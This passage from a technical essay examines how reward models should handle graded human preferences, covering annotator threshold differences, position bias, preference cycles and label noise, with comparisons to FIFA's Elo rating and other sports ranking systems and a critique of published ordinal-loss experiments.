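| Both equally often | 1.02 | 1.91 | 2.62 |
| Narrow annotator only | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Wide annotator only | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

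When both annotators grade every pair, the bias is modest. The largest difference is estimated to be 13% smaller than it is, because the mixture of two grading habits looks like extra noise. The bias is much worse when only one annotator grades each pair. If response X truly leads Z by 1 and Y truly leads Z by 2, but the narrow annotator grades the first pair and the wide annotator grades the second, the fitted model estimates a larger difference for the first pair and ranks X above Y.

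If the developer assigns annotators at random, much of this error becomes noise that averages out over similar pairs. But if the developer assigns them by specialism, so that the narrow annotator grades all the programming prompts and the wide annotator grades all the poems, the reward model will exaggerate differences between programs relative to differences between poems, however much data the developer collects.

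*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) measured differences in scale use with PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated responses from 0 to 100. For each of 1,394 people, Raj fitted a line that converts a reward model's output into that person's ratings, then pulled it towards the average line, more strongly for people with few ratings. This correction reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3 but left the proportion of correctly ordered pairs unchanged at 68.3%, as one would expect, since it only shifts and stretches each person's scale.

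Part of this gain doesn't apply to pairwise grades. If someone rates everything 10 points too high, the error is the same for both responses and cancels when they are compared. Raj found that most of the improvement came from correcting such shifts, and that differences in slope, which do affect comparisons, contributed less. He also found that correcting by demographic group is a poor substitute for correcting each person's ratings. Of six characteristics, only gender had a detectable relationship with the fitted lines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in one of the lines' two parameters.

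A developer can test whether annotators use different thresholds by having several of them grade the same pairs, fitting separate thresholds for each annotator, and checking whether the separate thresholds improve the log score on new grades. Cattelan reports a simple measure of an annotator's grading habits, the probability of choosing each grade for two equally good responses.

The same models can correct for differences in how judges use the grades. Cattelan describes thresholds that depend on the judge's characteristics plus a random component, which prevents a judge with few grades from getting extreme thresholds. A simpler version scales a common set of thresholds by one number per annotator. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a related correction, with an offset and a slope for each clinician, for clinicians' preferences among answers to mental-health questions.

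Kaufmann and colleagues avoid modelling the thresholds by comparing preference strengths only within each annotator's judgments. They train the reward model to give larger reward differences to pairs where the annotator reported a clear preference than to pairs where the same annotator reported a slight one. On MultiPref, this raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 percentage points over the plain loss, a gain well within chance variation (p = 0.41). MultiPref has only two levels of strength, so this was a weak test of whether grades help once differences in how annotators use them are removed.

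### Thresholds that shift with the task

One annotator may also use different standards for different tasks. A wrong line of code can make a program useless, so an annotator might reserve "slightly better" for matters of style when grading code but use it for almost everything when grading poems. The effect on the rewards is the same as in the table above, with tasks in place of annotators. Reinforcement learning would then give too much weight to tasks with narrow thresholds when it trades improvements on one prompt against losses on another.

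This is plausible but not established. HelpSteer3's multilingual grades are distributed differently from the rest, but they also came from a different vendor. Wang and colleagues report that the multilingual grades have the same single-peaked shape as those in HelpSteer2, which weakens any explanation based on language alone. Having both vendors grade the same pairs would separate their habits from differences between the tasks.

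In Christensen's framework, thresholds can depend on observed variables such as the task. Cattelan cites a model by R. J. Henery in which the thresholds depend on the objects being compared. Glickman's chess model, in which stronger players draw more often, addresses a similar problem. But thresholds and noise can't both vary freely by task, because each task would then have its own arbitrary unit of reward. A developer has to assume that one of the two is the same across tasks.

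### The response shown first or second

Judges may favour a response because of its position. The term used to model home advantage in sport can also represent this effect. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) adds a constant δ to the difference in strength, which moves every threshold in the same direction. If the order is random, ignoring a small δ does little harm, because each response gains from its position about as often as it loses. But if a developer always shows the newest model's response second, the position effect becomes part of that model's reward.

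In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Varin and Firth's formula for δ turns these percentages into a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations in favour of the second response. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second response may make a stronger impression because annotators read it last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness ratings also favoured Response 2, by 39.3% to 33.9%, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, since position could affect the ratings too. In HelpSteer3, the average grade is almost exactly zero.

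If a developer swaps the two responses for a random half of the annotators, any average preference for one position must come from the judges. The developer can then estimate δ and set it to zero when computing rewards.

Position is a greater problem for automated judges that read both responses together. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the paper tested its evaluator with the preferred response always first and found 94.9% accuracy. In a test with both orders, the evaluator chose whichever response came first in 75.8% of pairs. Averaging its scores over the two orders removes this effect. An ordinary reward model scores each response separately, so position is not part of its input, but it can still learn from labels that position has distorted.

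### Preferences that no single score can represent

A reward model assumes that one number per response can explain all the comparisons. Groups of people can violate this even if each person is consistent, as *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds of annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair.

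Log-odds provide a test. For any three responses, a single score per response requires that

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0

In this example the sum is 3 log 2, or 2.08. In Xing's example of easy and subtle differences, it is 2.0 even though a true reward exists. A nonzero sum therefore shows that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, but not why.

Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can explain was 4.2% of the total. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The failure is real but small, since the best scores lose only about 0.003 bits per vote. When Xing counted ties as half-wins, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06). The votes also cover many prompts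 and users, so they don't show that any one person's preferences are circular.

Developers can't run this test on a dataset with one pair per prompt. For such datasets, Pukdee and colleagues suggest looking at how the responses were produced. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are statistically independent of each other. This condition fails when someone wrote the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Developers then have reason to suspect that the model is wrong, but not proof, because a Bradley–Terry model can still fit when the responses aren't independent.

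If preferences form a cycle because groups have different tastes, a separate reward function for each group can represent the cycle. Other methods predict the preference for each pair directly, without rewards. They can represent any cycle, but they don't provide reward differences.

### One wrong "much better"

An annotator who confuses the two responses may report a strong preference for the worse one. The effect on the estimate depends on the slope of the loss for this label and the curvature of the loss for the correct labels. The ordered logit and margin losses have slopes of at most 1, and the weighted loss has a slope of at most 3. Least squares, which treats the grades as measurements and minimises ½(Δ − Z)², has a slope that grows with the size of the error.

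The table below is for a pair with a true difference of 2, graded by judges from the running example. It shows the pull of one mistaken grade of −3, and the fitted difference before and after we replace 5% of the grades with −3. We fix the ordered logit's thresholds at their true values.

| Loss | Pull of one wrong label | Fitted Δ, no errors | Fitted Δ, 5% errors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
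| Ordered logit | 0.99 | 2.00 | 1.83 | −8% |
| Margins 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 4.59 | 3.96 | −14% |
| Least squares on grades | 4.60 | 1.60 | 1.37 | −14% |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.92 | 2.38 | 1.85 | −22% |
| Weights 1, 2, 3 | 2.82 | 2.73 | 1.85 | −32% |

Wrong labels distort the estimate most under the weighted loss, although a single wrong label pulls harder under least squares. At the weighted loss's fitted difference of 2.73, a correct "much better" label exerts an upward pull of only 0.18, so about fifteen are needed to balance one mistake. Under least squares, the pull of each correct label grows as the estimate moves away from it. The ordered logit's limited slope restricts the pull of a wrong label, and its middle grades help hold the estimate in place.

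Least squares can estimate rewards poorly even though it resists outliers. It assumes equal steps between grades, and because the average grade can never exceed 3, large differences in reward bunch together. *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* (2024) cites Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke's argument that linear models of ordered categories can distort effect sizes and even reverse differences between groups.

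The rate of such mistakes is hard to measure because a surprising grade may be a sincere opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes asking annotators to rate the same items more than once, including some with an obvious answer. The differences between an attentive annotator's repeated ratings of the obvious items give a baseline. The paper suggests treating a repeated rating as inconsistent if it differs from the earlier one by an amount more than 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the baseline average.

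HelpSteer2's cleaning removes many mistakes, but it also removes sincere dissent, so the remaining grades imply less noise and larger reward differences. A likelihood can allow for mistakes without deleting anything. Suppose that a small fraction λ of grades are random:

P(Z = z) = (1 − λ) × P_logit(Z = z | Δ) + λ/7

With λ = 5%, the pull of the wrong label in the table falls from 0.99 to 0.47. If the fitted difference were 5, the pull would be only 0.04, because the grade would then be far more likely to come from a random slip than from an honest impression.

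## What has sports ranking shown about weighting and modelling?

Sports federations face much the same estimation problem as developers of reward models. A team's skill is latent and must be inferred from graded comparisons, since a team can draw, win by one goal or win by five. Federations and statisticians have tried both hand-set weights and probability models on these results. They can also test each method by checking its predictions against the undisputed scores of later matches.

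### The Elo rating as a likelihood

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess in the late 1950s. After each game, a player's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score)

A win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the step K controls how far one result can move a rating. FIFA adopted a version for men's national teams in 2018 and still uses it. In FIFA's version, a team's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/600)), where d is its lead in rating points, so a team rated 1600 has an expected score of 0.59 against a team rated 1500.

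FIFA sets K by the importance of the match, from 5 for the least important friendlies to 60 for World Cup matches from the quarter-finals onwards. The stronger team would gain 2 points for beating the team rated 1500 in such a friendly and 24 for beating it in a World Cup quarter-final.

As Szczecinski and Djebbi showed, counting a draw as half a win amounts to assuming Davidson's model with τ = 2. Szczecinski and Roatis (2022), in *FIFA ranking*, extended the argument to FIFA's version. They start from a weighted negative log-likelihood,

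Σ_matches w × [−log P(result | Δ)]

where P is Davidson's model with τ = 2 and w is FIFA's K divided by 5, so w runs from 1 to 12. The derivative of one term with respect to a team's skill is proportional to w × (expected score − actual score). A small step downhill after each match is therefore FIFA's update. The match is exact only for the logistic curve. With the normal curve that Elo originally used, the rule only approximates a likelihood step, as Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows.

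This likelihood is a reconstruction, since FIFA's own document doesn't mention one. It gives the importance weights a clear meaning, with one World Cup quarter-final counting as much as twelve minor friendlies, and lets us test whether that weighting is a good idea.

### FIFA's importance weights

Szczecinski and Roatis collected the 2,964 matches that 210 national teams played between June 2018 and October 2021. They fitted one fixed skill per team to all the matches except one, predicted the omitted match, and repeated this for every match. They used an approximation to avoid thousands of refits. A penalty on large skills kept the estimates finite for teams such as American Samoa, which lost all four of its matches.

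The table gives the log scores for predicting a win, draw or loss. The last column converts each log score into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual results.

| Model | Log score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Official importance weights | 0.960 | 38.3% |
| Equal weights | 0.948 | 38.8% |
| Equal weights, home advantage | 0.918 | 39.9% |
| The same, with a fitted draw parameter | 0.860 | 42.3% |
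| The same, with optimised goal-difference weights | 0.852 | 42.7% |
| Probability model of the goal difference, with home advantage | 0.845 | 43.0% |

For comparison, always predicting the overall frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins would score about 1.04.

The official importance weights gave worse predictions than equal weights. When Szczecinski and Roatis optimised the weights, most fell between 0.7 and 1.2, and the log score stayed at 0.948.

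A second test was more favourable to FIFA. It ran the rating match by match, as FIFA does, and measured the squared error of the expected score. The official system had an error of 0.1295. Multiplying all its steps by 2.4 reduced the error to 0.1262, the same as with equal weights and a suitable step. In that test, the extra error came from steps that were too small, and the weights neither helped nor hurt.

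A weight makes statistical sense if some observations are more reliable than others. A World Cup match matters more to FIFA and to fans, but its result isn't necessarily twelve times as informative about the two teams' skills. The argument for weighting strong preferences in reward modelling is better because it is based on reliability.

Under another of FIFA's hand-set rules, teams lose no points for defeats in the knockout stage of a tournament. Belgium kept 85 points this way after four defeats, two against France and two against Italy. Without this rule and a smaller one about penalty shootouts, France would have led the ranking in October 2021, and Belgium would have been third instead of first.

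### Home advantage and draws

To model home advantage, Szczecinski and Roatis add a constant to Δ for a team playing in its own country. The fitted constant is about 0.69 in the units used here, which doubles the odds of a home win against an away win between equal teams. The raw results show nearly the same effect. Home teams won 51% of their matches and lost 27%, while at neutral venues the team listed first won 39% and lost 37%. FIFA's rating for women's teams already includes home advantage.

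Fitting the draw parameter brought the largest improvement in the table. With τ = 2, FIFA's system implies that two equal teams draw half their matches, while the fitted value of 0.8 implies 29%. The share of correctly predicted results also rose from 56% to 61%. With τ = 2, the model predicts far too many draws because a draw is the most likely result whenever Δ is between −1.39 and 1.39, whereas with τ = 0.8 a draw is never the most likely result.

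### Weighting goals or modelling them

The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to graded preferences because they compare two ways of using the size of a win. One keeps the win/draw/loss model and gives big wins more weight. Szczecinski's *G-Elo* lists several rating systems that do this, including Hvattum and Arntzen's for football and Kovalchik's for tennis. The rating site eloratings.net uses weights that rise from 1 for draws and one-goal wins to 2 for five-goal wins. On the FIFA data, weights of this kind scored 0.949, no better than ignoring the margin.

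Szczecinski and Roatis then let the data choose the weights:

| Goal difference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised weight | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The weights rise with the size of the win, as in the usual heuristics, but a draw gets more than three times the weight of a one-goal win, which was not part of any earlier heuristic.

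The other way is to model the goal difference itself. Suppose the home team's goals follow a Poisson distribution with mean e^(c + u) and the away team's a Poisson distribution with mean e^(c − u), where u is the difference in skill plus any home advantage. The goal difference then follows what statisticians call a Skellam distribution. The fitted c is 0, so two equal teams at a neutral venue score one goal each on average and draw 31% of the time. The rating update becomes

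K × (actual goal difference − expected goal difference)

This model has only two parameters besides the skills and the penalty, but it predicted results slightly better than the model with six optimised weights.

The update also suggests why narrow wins got such low weights. If a favourite expected to win by three goals wins by one, the goal model lowers the favourite's rating, but a weighted win/draw/loss model raises it because a win always scores above expectation. A small weight only limits this error. The weighted loss for graded preferences has the same defect, since no positive weight can make a "slightly better" grade reduce a reward difference that is already too large.

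Szczecinski and Roatis were cautious about the goal model. They compared its log score of 0.845 with the 0.857 of their simplest weighting, which gives every win a weight of 0.6 and every draw a weight of 1, and called it "at least debatable" whether the gain justified replacing the algorithm. They also warned of numerical problems, because the expected goal difference has no upper limit. They recommended that FIFA use weights if it wanted to take goals into account.

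The margin of victory adds little, whether it is used as a weight or modelled through goals. Estimating team skills from wins, draws and losses improves the log score by about 0.18 over the overall frequencies, and using goals improves it by at most another 0.015. Updating ratings match by match and scoring the second half of the data also showed small gains, with goal-difference weights improving the log score from 0.841 to 0.837. The weights left the top five teams in the same order, while the goal model replaced France with Brazil at the top and brought Portugal and Spain into the top five.

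Other comparisons also favour modelling the goals. *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* (Ley, Van de Wiele and Van Eetvelde, 2017) tested ten models on domestic leagues and national teams. Two kinds of Poisson model predicted best, ahead of the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

The international volleyball federation's official ranking already uses a threshold model. A match ends when one team wins three sets, so there are six possible results, from 0–3 to 3–0. The federation calculates the probability of each from the difference in skill between the teams. However, *FIVB ranking* (2024) points out that the federation's rating update does not follow straightforwardly from this model.

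### Graded results in the Premier League and the NFL

Reward-model developers work with graded judgments rather than numeric scores such as goals, so the closest sporting counterpart to their problem is a model that sorts score margins into grades. *G-Elo* does this with an adjacent-category model. For English football's Premier League, the seven-grade version separates wins by one goal, two goals, and three or more. For the National Football League (NFL) in America, it separates wins by up to 5 points, 6 to 10 points, and more than 10.

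Szczecinski set the model's parameters on five seasons and tested it on the next five. He scored only the second half of each test season, to give the ratings time to settle, which left 950 Premier League matches and 640 NFL games. Every version predicted a win, draw or loss, so the scores are comparable.

| | Overall frequencies | Three outcomes | Five grades | Seven grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
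| Premier League, log score | 1.054 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.968 |
| Premier League, correct | 47.6% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| NFL, log score | 0.688 | 0.630 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| NFL, correct | 55.9% | 63.8% | 65.3% | 66.6% |

Grades improved the log score in both sports, but by much less than knowing who won earlier matches did. In the Premier League, the seven-grade model had the best log score but predicted five fewer results correctly than the three-outcome model. Counting correct predictions, as the usual reward-model benchmarks do, can therefore miss what grades add.

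*G-Elo* also contains a neat method for estimating how much each grade should count. In the training seasons, home teams won by one or two goals in 35.3% of matches and away teams in 22.6%. For wins by three or more goals, the figures were 11.4% and 5.1%. Home advantage pushes every match in a known direction, and in an adjacent-category model, the log-odds that a win of a given size goes to the home team are proportional to that grade's slope:

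log(35.3/22.6) = 0.45 and log(11.4/5.1) = 0.80

A narrow win should count a little over half as much as a big one, which is close to the ratio that even spacing would give. Although the calculation treats the teams as roughly equal, the resulting model predicted new seasons slightly better than one with slopes and intercepts optimised on individual matches.

A developer could try something similar with pairs where one response comes from a language model known to be stronger. If "much better" grades favour the stronger model by log-odds of 1.5 and "slightly better" grades by 0.5, "much better" should have about three times the slope of "slightly better". The developer could then estimate the ratio instead of setting it by hand, although the estimate would be less accurate for pairs that differ widely in quality.

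### Better predictions from the same ratings

A model can get a better log score without estimating skill any better. In *New insights into Elo algorithm*, Szczecinski kept FIFA's published ratings for 5,719 matches up to July 2024 and changed only the formula that turns a rating difference into probabilities. He fitted this formula to matches from November 2020 to November 2022 and tested it on the next 20 months.

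| Prediction formula, with FIFA's ratings unchanged | Log score |
|---|---|
| The formula implied by FIFA's algorithm | 0.998 |
| Draw rate and matching scale taken from past frequencies | 0.904 |
| The same, with home advantage | 0.894 |
| Draw parameter, scale and home advantage all fitted | 0.891 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting the draw rate and the scale. In a simulation with known skills, refitting the prediction formula for Elo ratings improved the score from 1.118, with the formula implied by the Elo algorithm, to 0.987. A rating algorithm that used the true model of the results scored 0.984. Szczecinski concludes that the gains reported in *FIFA ranking* and *G-Elo* came mostly from better prediction formulas and much less from better ratings.

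This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which counting ties as half-wins left reward differences almost proportional to the true ones. The implicit assumption of 50% draws makes the predicted probabilities inaccurate but distorts the ratings very little.

It also weakens the comparison between goal weights and the goal model. The two use different formulas for the probability of a draw, which may explain part of the gap between 0.852 and 0.845. The comparison between official and equal importance weights doesn't have this problem, because both versions used the same formula. To compare the ratings themselves, Szczecinski and Roatis would have had to fit the same prediction formula to each set of skills.

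The scale needs correcting because estimated skills contain errors. When one team's estimated lead is large, part of it is usually luck, so predictions should shrink it. In a simulation without draws and with a large step size (K = 60), dividing rating differences by 1.45 gave the best predictions. This lowers the predicted chance of winning with a 174-point lead from 73% to 67%.

FIFA's ratings had the opposite problem, with differences that were too small and needed stretching by about 45%, because the ratings had not yet spread out from their starting values. A team that only plays friendlies with K = 10 needs about 104 matches to remove 63% of its initial error. After six years, 80% of teams had not reached that stage.

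A reward model's scale can be wrong for similar reasons, such as stopping training early or penalising large rewards. A developer can hold the rewards fixed and fit one multiplier, along with the thresholds, to graded pairs the model was not trained on. This corrects the scale, but not the order of the responses or the relative sizes of their differences. The developer should correct each reward model this way before comparing two training losses by log score, because otherwise the better score may only reflect a better scale.

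### What is a draw worth?

League tables also assign numbers to grades. English football gave two points for a win until 1981 and has given three since, with one for a draw. The choice of points can decide a title. In 2018/19, Manchester City won 32 games and drew 2, and Liverpool won 30 and drew 7. City finished first by 98 points to 97, but Liverpool would have won by 67 to 66 under the old rule.

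In *Ranking by points and ordinal models*, Szczecinski compared the points rules of nine leagues, counting a league again when its rule changed. For each season he fitted an adjacent-category model and measured how closely the points table matched the order of the fitted skills, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Leagues with three points for a win scored between 0.952 and 0.965, and leagues with two points scored exactly 1. The perfect score follows from the model, in which a draw must be worth half a win, and from the schedule, in which every team met every other equally often, so it is not evidence for the two-point rule. These figures don't measure how well the tables predict future matches.

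Volleyball and ice hockey are more informative because the model could estimate the value of their intermediate results. Italy's volleyball league gives three points for both a 3–0 and a 3–1 win, but the model's estimates space all six results almost evenly, with these two as far apart as any other neighbours. A table with evenly spaced points agreed with the fitted skills at 0.993, compared with 0.963 for the league's own rule. In North America's National Hockey League, even spacing raised the agreement from 0.907 to 0.965.

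Schedules had a smaller effect. Between 2005 and 2007, some hockey teams never met while others met eight times a season. Even with fitted points, the table ordered 3.2% of team pairs differently from the model, mostly pairs with nearly equal totals.

*Why winning a soccer game is worth 5 points* (Szczecinski, 2023) values a draw very differently, using a model in which the better team wins, draws or loses with the same three probabilities in every match, however large the gap in skill. In eight English, German and Spanish leagues under the three-point rule, the estimated probabilities were 49%, 27% and 24%. The better team is only slightly more likely to draw than to lose, so a draw is weak evidence of quality, worth about a fifth of a win. Under the two-point rule, the estimates for draws and losses were equal, so a draw was worth nothing.

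So nobody can determine the value of a result from the data without a model. The claim that one "much better" is worth three "slightly betters" also depends on a model. Szczecinski also suggests that the three-point rule changed how often teams drew, although he compares different decades, and football changed in other ways too. Annotators might likewise use a grade differently if the guidelines change what it stands for, and slopes or thresholds estimated from an earlier round of annotation would then no longer fit.

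### From match results to grades

Of the evidence from sports ranking, the evidence about hand-set weights applies best to reward modelling. FIFA's weights seemed reasonable but didn't help, and nobody had guessed the shape of the optimised goal weights. A developer who weights strong preferences by 3 and slight ones by 1 should at least compare those weights with equal weights on new data.

The evidence about modelling margins carries over less well. Sports models can use the same thresholds or slopes for every match because goals are always counted the same way. Grades are opinions, so a model of them may need different thresholds or slopes for each judge. Even counted margins can mislead. A losing ice hockey team often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker in the last minutes, and *G-Elo* suggests recording a win more cautiously if its last goal went into the empty net.

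Teams are also compared far more often than responses. The national teams in the FIFA study played an average of 28 matches each, so most faced several opponents, whereas a typical response appears in only one comparison. Sports data can show how well a model describes results given the teams' skills, but not how well a network generalises to new text.

The order in which annotators read two responses can affect their judgments, as home advantage affects matches, but the effect seems much smaller. In HelpSteer2, annotators slightly preferred the second response, a shift of 0.13 in log-odds, which is about a fifth of the home advantage in international football. Modelling order is therefore unlikely to improve predictions as much as modelling home advantage did.

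The final difference is in how the models are tested. A sports model is tested on new matches between the teams, while a reward model is tested on more opinions, often from the same group of annotators. If those annotators tend to favour long answers, a reward model can improve its log score on new grades by learning to favour long answers too, whether or not they are better.

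## What have experiments with reward models shown?

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the most direct test of the likelihood approach. They trained reward models on the same graded pairs with six different losses and compared how well the models ordered new pairs. Three were the hand adjustments (margins, weights and soft labels). The other three were ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, ordered logit with free thresholds, and the all-threshold loss.

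### Six losses on the same grades

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models, versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which gave six reward models per loss. They measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and ignores style. Guessing scores 50% on both.

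The table shows each loss's average score over its six models, in per cent. The last column shows how often each loss came first in the twelve comparisons (six models on two benchmarks).

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Times first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Weights | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Margins | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |
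| Ordered logit, free thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit did best on average on both benchmarks. It beat soft labels in eleven of the twelve comparisons and weights in nine. It also beat margins in nine and tied with them in one. Its average lead over the hand adjustments was between 1.0 and 4.7 points, a little less than the 2–5% the paper claims.

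The other two ordinal losses did worse on average than both margins and weights, so learned thresholds alone don't explain the result. The version with free thresholds is especially puzzling because it has the same likelihood as the symmetric version and only three more parameters, which should be easy to estimate from thousands of graded pairs. If the judgments are symmetric, the free thresholds should settle close to mirror images, and the two versions should perform alike. Instead, the free version scored 3.4 points lower on RewardBench, a larger gap than that between the symmetric version and margins. Either the free thresholds made training less stable or a good part of these differences is due to chance.

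### How much could be chance?

Afsharrad and colleagues ran each configuration once, with the random seed fixed at 0, so their tables don't show how much a score would change if they repeated the training.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model thirty times on MultiPref, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. With the plain Bradley–Terry loss, the RewardBench score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the runs of Afsharrad and colleagues vary as much, the difference between two losses' mean scores over six models has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The symmetric ordered logit's lead on RewardBench would then be about 1.3 standard errors over weights, 2.3 over margins and 3.5 over soft labels. These figures are approximate because the thirty runs also used different random splits of the data, which adds variation.

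The results show signs of instability. The Mistral and Zephyr starting models are both versions of Mistral 7B fine-tuned for chat, so they should behave similarly. Yet with soft labels on HelpSteer2, one reached 69.4% on RewardBench and the other 80.7%. The paper also reports two RM-Bench results for the symmetric ordered logit trained from Llama on clean HelpSteer2 grades. The overall scores are close, at 65.1% and 65.4%, but accuracy on the hard pairs is 48.7% in the first and 41.8% in the second. The second result may come from a shorter training run.

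Tuning may have favoured the ordinal losses. Afsharrad and colleagues tried six strengths for the threshold penalty and chose different values for different models and datasets. They describe no similar search over the margins, weights or soft labels used in the other three losses. They also excluded ordinal-loss checkpoints saved while the thresholds were changing abruptly, but had no equivalent filter for the other three losses.

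The main tables leave out the plain Bradley–Terry loss. This is a serious omission, because without that baseline we can't tell whether any of the six losses benefited from the grades. In earlier ablations, margins and weights improved on the plain loss by about a point or less. A loss that beats margins by 3 points on RewardBench therefore probably beats the plain loss too, but the experiment doesn't test this.

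It is also unclear how Afsharrad and colleagues handled ties. Their HelpSteer2 training set has 8,677 pairs, while Wang and colleagues had 6,766 after dropping pairs rated zero (ties), so Afsharrad and colleagues evidently kept the ties. The ordered logit assigns a probability to a tie, but a margin loss requires a winner, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to tied pairs under that loss. Some of the ordered logit's lead could come from training on the tied pairs, which make up 22% of the data.

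### Predicting the grade

A model with thresholds can predict both the winner and the grade. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. They also asked whether a developer could get the same result more easily by training with a hand-adjusted loss, freezing the rewards and then fitting thresholds.

| Training loss | Average error, in grades | Exact | Within one grade | Within two |
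|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, thresholds learned with rewards | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Margins, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Weights, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |

An exact-match accuracy of 29.7% is better than it looks, because judges vary and even a model that knew the true reward difference Δ would often miss the exact grade. In the running example, the most likely grade has a probability of only 25.8% at Δ = 1 and 35.4% at Δ = 2. HelpSteer2's cleaned grades are less noisy than individual judgments, so the best achievable accuracy there is probably higher. On HelpSteer3's validation data, the symmetric ordered logit was exactly right about 55% of the time and within one grade about 85% of the time, and the paper emphasises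 these figures. HelpSteer3 is a larger dataset, and its grades cluster near −2 and +2, which may make them easier to predict.

The comparison with thresholds fitted afterwards is much less convincing. About 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs have a grade of zero, so a model that always predicted a tie would be exactly right about 22% of the time. All three frozen models were exactly right less often. The weighted model's average error was 2.67 grades, while always predicting a tie would give at most 2.34, since no grade is more than 3 away from zero and 22% are zero.

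When fitted thresholds do worse than a constant guess, the fitting procedure is a likely cause. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same pairs that had trained the rewards. A network that has seen a pair many times gives it a larger reward difference than it would give a new pair, so thresholds that suit the training pairs may be wrong for new ones. The margin model's average error rose from 0.99 grades on the training pairs to 2.18 on the test pairs. The error of the soft-label model, whose targets limit the size of its reward differences, rose only from 1.61 to 1.73. The procedure also had no multiplier to correct the scale of the rewards. A fair test would include one, as Szczecinski did for football ratings, and fit it to new pairs along with the thresholds.

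The paper also treats predicting the grade whose interval contains Δ as equivalent to predicting the most probable grade. The two predictions can differ, as they do at Δ = 1 in the running example.

### Training on corrupted grades

In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues added noise to the HelpSteer2 grades and retrained the symmetric ordered logit from Llama. One kind of noise moved a grade up or down one step, with equal probability. The other replaced the grade with one drawn at random from all seven. The table gives RewardBench accuracy, which was 84.3% with clean grades.

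| Share of grades corrupted | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by one step | 82.8% | 82.9% | 80.8% | 84.6% |
| Replaced at random | 80.4% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 53.2% |

The stability in the first row seems to arise because RewardBench checks only which response scores higher, and the noise leaves nearly all the evidence about that intact. A one-step move can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it can never reverse a preference. Afsharrad and colleagues instead attribute the stability to thresholds that absorb systematic biases, but this noise isn't systematic, because it is equally likely to go up or down.

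Replacing grades at random reverses a smaller share of preferences than the share of grades replaced. Three of the seven possible grades favour each response, so replacing a quarter of the grades reverses only about 11% of the preferences. With three quarters replaced, 57% of the grades still favour the correct response and 32% favour the wrong one.

The experiment included no other loss, so it doesn't show that the ordered logit resists noise better than weights or margins do. It also didn't test the bias that seems most likely in practice, in which some annotators use wider thresholds than others.

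These runs give another indication of how much scores vary. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 80.4% with clean grades, 72.6% with three quarters of the grades moved by one step, and 88.1% with all of them moved. There is no obvious reason for more noise to improve reasoning, so the 15.5-point difference between the last two scores probably reflects chance in training.

### Smaller errors or smaller rewards?

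Afsharrad and colleagues compared the ordered logit with the plain Bradley–Terry loss once. They trained a Llama model with each loss on HelpSteer2 and examined the RewardBench pairs that each model ordered wrongly. The plain model made 433 errors and the ordered logit model made 282. In these errors, the worse response's reward exceeded the better one's by an average of 3.83 for the plain model and 0.50 for the ordered logit model. They present the 87% reduction in this average gap as evidence of better calibration and as a critical advantage for reinforcement learning.

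The two averages are on different scales. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would also bring its average error to 0.50, without changing how it ranks any pair. The penalty on the thresholds helps keep the ordered logit's rewards small, and the plain model had no such penalty.

The two error distributions also seem to have similar shapes once we allow for scale. The plain model's largest errors are about 20, or 5.2 times its average, and the ordered logit's are about 2.5, or 5.0 times its average. If the ordered logit were confidently wrong less often relative to its own scale, we would expect its ratio to be clearly smaller.

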